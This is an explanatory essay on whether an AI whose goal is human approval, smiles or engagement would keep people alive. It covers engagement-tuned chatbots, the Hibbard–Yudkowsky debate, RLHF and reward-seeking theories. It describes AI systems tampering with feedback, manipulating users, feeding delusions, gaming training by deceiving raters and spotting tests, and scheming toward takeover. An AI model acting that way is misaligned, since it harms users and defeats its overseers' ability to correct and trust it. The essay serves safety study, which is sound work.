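# AI goals defined over human responses: would people survive a system that wants approval, smiles or engagement?

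## What is a goal defined over human responses?

A human-response goal is a goal that an artificial intelligence (AI) pursues for its own sake and whose success is defined by a human reaction, such as approving, smiling, clicking or staying in a conversation. In the standard example of a dangerous AI goal, a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and would have no lasting reason to keep anyone alive. A machine that wants approval seems to have such a reason, because approval has to come from somebody. How much this protects people depends on exactly what the machine wants, since "approval" can mean a state of mind, a gesture or an entry in a log.

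Companies already tune chatbots to keep people talking. Chai Research runs an app where users chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took 50 million partial conversations from that app, each ending with a chatbot reply, and labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, the label y was 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation stopped there. They trained a small neural network on these labels to estimate R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far), the probability that the user would write back after reply r. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and showed the user only the one with the highest R.

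In live tests, adding the scoring network to the chatbot lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%, and the best version in a month-long test raised the share of new users still active on day thirty by about 30%. More training data gave longer conversations, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. Much bigger products have since adopted the practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers refined for engagement, among other things, through repeated week-long tests. Seven of eight new versions beat the baseline, and the strongest raised measured breadth of engagement by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

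Chai's chatbot did not have long conversations as a goal in any worrying sense, because its own parameters stayed the same and a filter chose among its drafts. But Irvine and colleagues presented the filter as a first step towards training the chatbot directly on the same score. Suppose someone used that score to train a system that could make plans, and the system later became far more capable than the people it talked to. Its goal might be for people to enjoy its company, for them to keep typing whether or not they enjoyed it, or for a number in Chai's database to go up. Or training might have left it with some other goal that had merely gone along with long conversations.

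### Goals, reward and capability

A final goal is something a system wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which people do to stay out of trouble and hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition, a chatbot that wanted users to keep typing would still want this as it became more intelligent, and would get better at making them do it. The thesis is about what is possible in principle and doesn't address which goals real training methods tend to produce.

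Superintelligence usually means an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Such an AI would have many more ways to obtain a human response than today's chatbots have, including ways its designers never considered.

An AI is misaligned when it aims at something other than what its designers intended, even if it understands what they intended. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can explain in the abstract why nobody should feed a vulnerable person's delusions but has kept feeding them in long conversations. Whether or not the book's wider argument is right, the example shows the difference between knowing what would be good and acting on it, which people often confuse.

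Reward is a number that a training process computes from a system's behaviour and uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can supply the scores themselves, but that is slow, so developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and use its predictions instead. Chai's scoring network is a reward model of a sort, but it predicts whether the user will write back rather than how a person would rate the reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give replies that people rate highly, usually uses a reward model too.

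Rewarding a system for approval does not necessarily make it want approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. The paper uses "reward-seeking" only for a model whose beliefs about the grader guide what it does, and it divides reward-seekers into two kinds. A terminal reward-seeker treats reward or a grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental reward-seeker seeks approval as a means to some further objective, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later.

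An AI has a goal defined over human responses only if it wants those responses for their own sake. This matters for human survival because an AI that seeks approval only to avoid being retrained will have no use for that approval once people can no longer retrain it. The two kinds of AI could behave the same way for years.

### The response chain

The response chain has four links, which connect a chatbot's reply to the number that training uses. The first is an event, such as the reply appearing on a screen. The second is the reader's judgement or feeling, perhaps that the answer is right or that someone has finally understood them. An outward response may follow as the third link, such as a smile, a press on a thumbs-up button, or another message. The fourth is the signal that software records.

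Chai's developers used records of user behaviour to infer whether replies were captivating, assuming that a captivated user will tend to keep writing and to come back. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but their own results show that these behaviours are only loosely linked. In a thirty-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue with one that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another. The first lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%, while the second lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Conversation length and retention are both records of "engagement", but a system that strongly optimized for one would choose different replies from a system that optimized for the other.

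Stated approval also differed from continued chatting. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with an error margin of 2.5 percentage points, so it may have had no effect. About 84% of ratings on the app were four stars, which may have left the model little to learn from. A one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length evidently depends on things that have little to do with what people think of the replies.

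A user can also keep talking to a chatbot for bad reasons. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports tests that rewarded a chatbot for one user signal at a time. Rewarding only the length of users' messages raised every marker of distress and drew out rumination. Rewarding signals of a good relationship lowered the distress markers, but users also wrote and disclosed less, so the drop may not have been an improvement. These dialogues were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would react this way, but they illustrate that a signal can improve while the feeling it is supposed to track stays the same or gets worse.

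So "users approve" does not yet specify a goal. The phrase could refer to any link after the first, whether the judgement, the outward response or the recorded signal. Joe Carlsmith similarly observes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that AIs that value doing well in training may care about different components of the reward process. They might then generalise very differently, with one manipulating sensor readings, another the human evaluations and another the numbers in a database. In ordinary training the judgement, response and signal mostly coincide, because a pleased user presses the button, which creates the record. They stop coinciding when a system gains options it did not have in training.

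| Where the goal attaches | What counts as success | Does it need a living human? | Cheapest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement or feeling | Someone thinks the reply is good, or feels pleased with it | It needs a mind that can judge or feel. Whether the mind must belong to a living human depends on how the goal picks out "users" | Change the person until nearly anything pleases them |
| Outward response | Someone smiles, presses thumbs-up or writes "great answer" | It needs something that performs the gesture, with or without a matching thought | Force or trigger the gesture directly, or have a machine perform it |
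| Recorded signal | The log shows a positive rating | No | Write the rating into the log |

"Cheapest" in the table means easiest for a system with great power over its surroundings. A present-day chatbot cannot rewire anyone's brain and normally cannot edit its own ratings, so flattery may be the best it can do. John Danaher's essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarises examples from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) that fit all three rows. An AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. One told to make them smile paralyses their faces into a grin. One that maximises its reward signal seizes the reward circuit and holds the signal at its maximum.

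The last row has a real-world counterpart. OpenAI at one point added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward it trained on, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. Of the goals in the table, this one also protects people least, because a positive log entry counts the same whether or not anyone pressed a button.

The first row also doesn't specify when people judge a reply. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, developers usually collect labels that record which of two replies people think is better within a single session. Training on these labels favours replies that feel supportive in the moment because they agree with users or accept their framing, even if users are worse off later. The first row covers both an AI that wants the approval people feel on reading a reply and one that wants the approval they would give a year later,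 but the two would treat their users quite differently.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function. They class both this and altering the reward program itself as tampering with the reward function. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) introduces a milder term, "feedback gaming", for getting users to give feedback that raises the reward without benefiting them. Its examples leave users' values largely unchanged, and the paper reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the person.

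The way a system would cheat depends partly on what its designers have blocked. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering, contrasts permanently replacing the mechanism that collects user ratings with nudging the average rating by directing users' attention. Replacing the mechanism has a large and lasting effect, which makes it an attractive target for any system searching for high ratings, but designers may also find it easier to rule out in advance. If engineers protect the recorded ratings well but leave the goal unchanged, the easiest remaining way to get high ratings is to influence the users.

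### Two ways of needing people

Discussions of whether an AI would keep humans around often focus on whether humans would be useful to it, and many compare humans to horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the horse population fell by more than 80% after peaking around 1910, as cars took over the work. The remaining horses were kept because they were still useful or because someone was fond of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the survival of humans alongside a superintelligence would depend on the same two conditions. They expect humans to stop being useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they note that a human and an AI playing chess as a team now do worse than the AI alone, and that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could build a range of AI minds more diverse than humans are.

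This is a strong argument about labour. Someone who needs workers needs the work done, and will stop needing the workers when a machine does it for less. A goal defined over human responses creates a different kind of need. If an AI wants living people to approve of it, then people are part of what it is trying to bring about, and a machine's approval would not satisfy the goal, however easy it was to produce. Better technology therefore does not by itself remove the AI's need for people.

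A goal may mention humans more loosely than its designers supposed. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, they argue, it could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, and better still by storing the clones with few resources. People who wanted eggs have kept great numbers of hens in unpleasant conditions, and have bred them into something different from the hens of a thousand years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy and free people are not the most efficient solution to "almost any problem". A goal about human approval is one of the better candidates for an exception, but as with the hens, an exception could keep a species going without doing its members much good.

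Such a system would also need people only for the period its goal covers. Carlsmith stresses that training directly pressures a model to do well within an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores, and that caring about reward within the episode differs from caring about reward for all time. An AI that wanted approval only within its current conversation would have no reason to keep anyone alive for the next one.

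### What could happen to the people

A superintelligence with a human-response goal could lead to three broad outcomes. In the first, it would leave people much as they are. They would remain recognisable persons, with memories, relationships, varied activities and the ability to refuse, and the AI would get approval from people living ordinary lives, perhaps by earning it.

The AI might instead alter or confine people. Living humans would still supply the responses, but the AI would have changed what they want or feel, or restricted their lives to whatever produces the responses.

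Or it might replace them with stand-ins. A stand-in is anything that passes the goal's test for a human response without being an ordinary living person, such as a simulation, an engineered organism or a program that presses the button. In a retelling by a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional chatbot Mink cages its users in one version of the story and replaces them with synthetic chat partners in another.

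A goal defined over the recorded signal leads fairly directly to replacement or to no responders at all, while one defined over the judgement leaves all three outcomes open. The line between altering people and replacing them is also blurry. An AI that bred humans to approve more readily would keep humanity in existence, possibly in enormous numbers, but nobody alive today would be among them.

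## Would an AI rewarded by smiles want smiles, happiness or something else?

Much of the debate about human-response goals goes back to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a visualization researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because he thought such laws were inevitably ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. Learning machines need something to reinforce their behaviour, and in *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed human happiness.

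Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and include the predictions in their values. Hibbard wanted this to make them love every human unconditionally, as a mother loves her children.

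He saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average. A machine that valued human company might force itself on people who would rather be alone, so he suggested that engineers reward it when people want to be with it, expecting it to attract company without imposing itself. But a machine could also earn that reward by making itself hard to leave. Chai's engineers used a similar reward two decades later.

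### Drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised two objections on a mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard quoted and answered both the next day in a message titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

One objection was that an AI could meet the goal with "euphoride", a made-up drug that induces euphoria. People would stay alive, with real smiles on real faces. They may even be happy in some sense, though they would have lost most of what usually makes happiness worth having.

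The other was that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would also meet it, though nobody would be happy or need to be alive. Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

The two objections need different answers. A detector that no mannequin could fool would still accept drugged people, because they are human, and a ban on drugging people would not rule out mannequins. In the response chain, the drug produces the feeling without its normal causes, while the mannequins produce the outward response without the feeling.

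Hibbard answered both by arguing that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. From that model it would learn to equate happiness with things like family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and drug addiction. Babies at first love their mothers for touch, warmth and milk, and those simple values grow into much richer ones. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never concluded that he should give her drugs or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

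The example of babies deserves more weight than Yudkowsky gave it, because simple rewards help produce a mind that cares about a person and not only about that person's signals. But babies also start with brains that evolved for attachment, and many adults do take drugs.

Hibbard's point about world models is weaker, because knowing what usually makes people happy gives a machine no reason to stick to the usual methods. Friends and family reliably make people smile now. But if a machine invented a drug that caused more smiles, an accurate model would predict that effect, and a more intelligent machine would have a more accurate model.

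### Smiley-faces and tanks

In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's detector hard-wired into it would end up tiling the galaxy with them. Hibbard responded indignantly in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), calling the assumptions contradictory because they required an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn to tell them apart.

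Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer two years later, in the essay *Magical Categories*. Its main illustration is a story that may not be true, and he had never managed to trace its source. In the story, researchers for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

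In general, a set of examples fits many different concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is a rule that sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so identifying a single concept from examples alone would require labelling every possible image. Any system that learns from fewer examples must therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others that fit the examples equally well.

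Yudkowsky applied this to smiles. Suppose an AI is trained on human smiles labelled "yes" and on frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled "no". Much later, the AI is a superintelligence and comes across galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley-faces. A concept that counts only human smiles fits all the training examples, but so does one that also counts the molecular smiley-faces.

Yudkowsky (2006) had told Hibbard in *Re: Two draft papers* that ordinary correction would come too late. A weak AI can't make molecular smiley-faces, so its programmers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, they will vastly outnumber the programmers' frowns. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that a weak AI that understood its situation would care little about the few smiles it could get from its programmers, because it would have far more to gain by behaving well until they trusted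 it.

The counting argument proves that examples alone don't determine a concept, but not that a real learner would settle on a concept that includes molecular smiley-faces. The same argument applies to cats, yet networks learn to recognise cats in new photographs because their inductive biases happen to suit the task. Yudkowsky himself said that the outcome depends on how the AI performs induction, and he had no detailed account of how that would go for smiles. Another commenter accepted his general point but found the smiley-faces far less plausible than the tanks, and suggested that a better example would have been an AI that drugged the water supply to make everyone content, which seems right.

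Still, Yudkowsky had a reason to expect a machine to have more trouble learning to recognize happiness than cats. People decide unfamiliar cases partly by asking what they care about, and examples from before a case came up don't record that reasoning. For example, someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone looking for happy people would leave her out. Similarly, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support, because life support did not exist then.

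### Telling things apart and valuing them

Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could distinguish a smiley-face from a face. Any program can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels. But the AI's behaviour depends on whether it counts both as successes, and examining the images can't settle that. In the 2006 exchange, he reversed the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they would have thought the network stupid for learning to detect tanks from the same photographs.

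Yudkowsky was right that an AI could understand what its designers meant and still want something else, just as people can know that artificial sweetener isn't sugar and still prefer it. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an AI skilled enough to control a galaxy could have almost any final goal, including maximizing the number of smiley-faces. Hibbard's original design makes this combination of skill and a mistaken goal more likely, because simple machines learn to detect happiness and engineers then freeze the detector into the values of a more capable machine. That machine might work out what the engineers had meant, but nothing in the design would change its values to match.

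Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took a position between the two in the comments on the essay. He thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not by accident. Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given thing, since an apple is a red object, a product of evolution and something to sell. He also thought Legg's point counted against Hibbard, because an AI that never confused smiles with happiness would go on pursuing smiles if its designers had reinforced smiles.

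Hibbard's better reply, in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), was that an AI does have to classify things as people do, but would learn to if its classifications were reinforced by agreement with people. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley-face is not a human. In a 2004 paper, he had already replaced hard-wiring with two learning processes that would run side by side. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The other would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded by the happiness that the first recognised.

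This is an improvement, because people could correct the machine the first time it mistook a mannequin for a person. But agreement is also a human response, so it can go wrong in the same ways. Yudkowsky's example of this was a tiny molecular speaker saying "Yes! Good job!" A machine rewarded for agreement has an incentive to produce it by any means available, so the safeguard works only while people can disagree.

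Earlier in the exchange, Hibbard had also listed rules for scoring happiness. The AI should rate a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing the miserable. It should combine people's scores by something like an average, so that it gains nothing just by changing how many people there are. It should also weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which is unfair if the question is whether anyone survives. An AI that really scored people this way, and correctly identified who counts as a person, would have a strong reason to keep everyone alive but no particular reason to leave them as they were.

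### Hibbard's concession

Hibbard later acknowledged that problem in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), writing that his AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. By 2008 he had changed what the AI should value to "long-term life satisfaction", but he accepted that every version of the idea since 2001 contained the error. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, which later researchers have modelled formally. He also proposed a replacement for his original idea.

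He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but he called it moot now that he had admitted what he saw as the real error.

The 2001 design fails either way, so the answer doesn't affect whether anyone should build it. But the two failures would be very different for people. Modified humans would still exist in some form and might feel very satisfied, whereas nobody would be left in a galaxy of smiley-faces.

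The concession also brought Hibbard closer to Yudkowsky's position than his note suggests. Giving people a drug that makes them euphoric is one way to modify them so they are easier to satisfy, and Yudkowsky had raised it nine years earlier. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, he supposed that Hibbard had given an AI exactly the right concept of a human smile, and predicted that the AI would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

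### From "make us smile" to "make us happy"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. The book presents the problem through a series of attempted repairs.

The series begins with the final goal "make us smile". Danaher's essay for the IEET explains that the programmers might imagine the AI telling jokes, but paralysing people's faces into smiles would work more dependably. If they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which the ban doesn't cover.

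So the programmers give up on outward signs and tell the AI to "make us happy". This rules out the frozen grin, because a paralysed person may be miserable. But the AI could still put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, and the brain need not be biological. In a blog post about Bostrom's book, the economist Winton Bates (2016) recounts that the AI might upload people's minds to computers and give them the digital equivalent of a drug. Bostrom then imagines the AI recording a short stretch of that bliss and replaying it for ever. Whether anyone has survived by then depends on whether the looping recording counts as "us".

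*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives Bostrom's answer to the obvious objection that such an intelligent machine would know what the programmers meant. The machine would know, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about what a machine can see rather than what it understands.

A more careful definition of happiness might help, but programmers would have to write it in code, and Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who defines it as the enjoyment of human potential still has to define enjoyment and potential, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses.

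*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers a definition from neuroscience in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI that maximised this gloss could rebuild people's brains to add as much of it as possible to one easily arranged experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. Human brains would at least continue to exist. But if the definition also covers reward signals in digital minds, the AI could replace human brains with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its signal as high as it will go.

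An AI that tried to satisfy people's desires instead of giving them pleasure would run into a similar problem. People's desires are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's. Muehlhauser and Helm thought it would probably be easier for the AI to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground than to run a utopia that suited them all.

The failure of several wordings doesn't prove that every wording would fail. These examples also assume that designers write the AI's goal as a short phrase, and that the AI pursues it literally with almost unlimited power. Developers of today's systems mostly don't write goals as phrases.

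### Whether modern networks change the argument

Modern neural networks learn concepts from examples and from huge amounts of text, so nobody has to define happiness in terms of memory addresses. Some critics think this undermines the older arguments, and they can point to a passage in Yudkowsky's essay that ridiculed the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, published in 2016, included a network that picked moves without looking ahead. That network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

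Yudkowsky's defenders correctly reply that AlphaGo at full strength also relied on search, but the example is still less convincing than it once was. More importantly, Go differs from happiness because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn which moves lead to a win. With happiness, nobody can supply correct labels for kinds of future that no one has yet imagined.

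Language models have also become good at everyday human concepts. Asked whether a molecular smiley-face is a happy person, one will almost certainly answer no. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which training data can't fully specify. That problem is smaller if machines learn human categories easily. His defenders, however, say his main point was always that an AI would understand and not care, which better understanding doesn't change.

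Both arguments appear in his writing, and modern networks affect them differently. Hibbard's plan needed a good detector of happiness before the AI became powerful, and engineers could build a much better one now than in 2001. In the comments on the essay, Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had worried that an AI might be able to design its own more capable successors before it could understand human values. The order has so far been more reassuring with language models, which could discuss human values fluently well before they could do much AI research on their own.

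A better detector would still learn from labels supplied by people, who make mistakes. If they sometimes take a forced smile for a happy one, "looks happy to the person labelling" fits the labels better than "is happy" does, and a more capable learner is more likely to find the concept that fits better. An AI that pursued that concept would arrange scenes that would look happy to someone who glanced at them, whether or not anyone was left to see them. This version of the smiley-face argument is stronger than the original because it depends on the network learning the labels well.

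A network could have a perfect concept of happiness without having happiness as its goal, as ChatGPT's record with delusional users illustrates. Hibbard and Yudkowsky assumed that reinforcing a machine with smiles would at least give it a goal about something like smiles. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has since challenged that assumption.

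## Can training on human reactions give an AI such a goal?

Whether Turner is right depends on what training methods like RLHF do to a network. RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate large amounts of text and can write passable replies. Engineers have the model write two replies to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this for thousands of prompts. The person may have excellent reasons for a choice, but engineers normally record only which reply the person chose.

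Engineers then train a reward model on those choices. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a number, R. The usual method turns the gap between two replies' numbers into a prediction about which one the person picked:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, it predicts that a person would choose A about 88% of the time. Training reduces the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one. Adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions the same, so a score of 3 only indicates how the raters would judge a reply against others to the same prompt.

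In the last step, the language model writes new replies and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that replies which scored better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. If engineers did nothing else, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then pushes up the average value of

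R(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to that reply, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The language model never has to see R. The score affects it from outside, by determining which way its parameters move and how far.

### Why training can't separate approval from goodness

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a contract lets them cancel without paying a fee. A clear, correct answer pleases the rater and gets a high score. A model might write that answer because it wants to inform the user, to win the rater's approval or to get a high number from the reward model, or because it has a habit of summarising contracts accurately. RLHF scores only the reply, so the reward is the same in all four cases.

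A model that says what is true and a model that says what raters believe earn different rewards when the rater makes a mistake. If the rater has overlooked a clause in a long document, a confident wrong answer may beat the correct one, and training then favours the model that says what raters believe. Hardly any cases favour the truthful model in the same way, because a good reply that the rater disapproves of could win only if the rater did something like press the wrong button.

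More careful raters make fewer mistakes, which reduces the advantage of seeking approval but doesn't reverse it. With very good raters, a model that always told the truth would lose only a little reward. Whether that loss would be enough to make a network seek approval instead depends on which goal it learns more easily, and nobody can yet predict this reliably.

Observing the finished model doesn't settle which goal it has either, because many objectives can explain the same behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calls this non-identifiability. Its method estimates a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single best guess, narrows the distribution with more evidence, and flags unfamiliar prompts for which the estimate is unreliable. That is useful for auditing a chatbot, but a superintelligence would face situations very unlike any its auditors could test, and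 its exact goal would matter most to people in those situations.

### The argument that capable models will seek reward

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of task using human feedback and some automated scores. Magma keeps training Alex until copies of it can do frontier science by themselves, and takes only basic and obvious safety measures.

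Cotra expects that Alex would understand its own training in detail, because it would work with people constantly, do machine-learning research, and have trainers who wanted it to know what it was. She compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Raters have predictable blind spots, so Alex would get more reward by exploiting them than by ignoring them. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, it would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the people in charge while disregarding their intentions whenever following them would reduce its reward.

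Ordinary fixes would change how Alex games its training but would not stop it from doing so. If Magma hired more thoughtful raters, Alex would have an incentive to learn how to manipulate thoughtful people. If Magma tried to tempt Alex into misbehaving, Alex would have an incentive to work out which temptations were tests. Even if Magma eliminated every case in which deception increased Alex's reward, honest obedience would only score as well as gaming the training.

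This is a strong argument about which behaviour earns the most reward, but a weaker one about what Alex would end up wanting. When Cotra writes that training "incentivizes" a behaviour, she means that the behaviour would earn more reward. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, though she believes it would.

Like Carlsmith, Cotra notes that an AI could care about different links in the response chain. Alex might want Magma's records to contain a high number, want certain people to enter a high number, or want certain people to believe in the long run that it is doing a good job. Nothing in her argument makes the two goals about people more likely than the one about records.

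Cotra also didn't insist that Alex would want reward in any sense. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want sex, companionship, money and prestige. Alex might similarly acquire drives that had helped it early in training, such as a drive to understand things or to finish tasks quickly. Cotra concluded that Alex would probably try to take control whatever its motives were, but what happened to people after a takeover might depend a great deal on those motives.

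### Turner's objection

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we should not expect training on reward to produce a system that wants reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it.

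His reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a robot tells a joke, its owner smiles, and the smile triggers a reward. Training will then make the robot more likely to tell jokes when people are nearby. The robot need not have been thinking about the smile, let alone the reward.

Simple agents sometimes learn the wrong thing in roughly this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a game-playing agent that engineers rewarded for collecting a coin, but that learned to run to the right. It learned neither the goal its designers intended nor a desire for reward.

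Turner has also asked what would go wrong if someone rewarded an agent whenever it made them smile. A common answer is that the agent would paralyse people's faces into grins, as in Bostrom's example, which Turner considers very speculative. That answer assumes that training would give the agent one dominant goal, and that this goal would happen to match the phrase people use to describe the set-up. Turner instead expects training to produce a range of separate tendencies, each triggered by particular situations.

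This is a good objection to inferring an AI's goal from a description of its reward, as Hibbard and many of the older warnings about smiles did. But the separate tendencies might not stay separate, because a more intelligent system could notice that its jokes, compliments and favours all lead to the same result and start to pursue that result directly. People sometimes do this, as when someone who enjoys praise for particular things realises that they want to be liked and starts planning how to achieve that. Nobody has shown that AIs must do the same. Some people who use the smile example say they meant it as an outcome that nobody knows how to rule out, not as a forecast.

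Turner added a note in September 2023 that limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without an explicit model of the world to plan with. The essay is still relevant to language models, because the note names Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as one of these methods, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes PPO as the basis of a common family of algorithms for language models.

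The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner more fundamentally. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One difficulty for Turner is that a training algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that plans, which could then plan to get reward.

Another difficulty is that a language model has probably read about RLHF, graders and cheating before anyone starts rewarding it, whereas a simple agent in a maze has no concept of reward for training to strengthen. If the model sometimes reasons about what a grader will check, and those attempts score better, then on Turner's own account training will strengthen that reasoning.

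Critics often point out that today's models cheat on tests, which looks like wanting reward. Turner replies that the models are mostly finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and that a model can do this without caring about its score. He is right that the cheating alone doesn't show the motive.

### Which motives survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to reason about motives that training doesn't distinguish between. Training keeps some "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's thinking that drive its actions, and weakens others. The model is used to identify patterns that are kept because of the actions they drive during training.

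*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the same authors, distinguishes fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. A fitness-seeker wants influence after training, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake. A schemer wants long-term power for some other purpose and tries to survive training as a means. A kludge is a patchwork of drives that happened to work in training, such as writing expected answers into code or flattering users. The best-adapted version of each would behave the same way during training but could behave very differently afterwards.

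A fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could each have a liking for approval. When human ratings determine the reward, approval leads almost directly to reward, so an AI that wanted approval for its own sake would be close to a fitness-seeker. A schemer would care about approval only while people could still retrain it. A kludge might want approval alongside dozens of other things.

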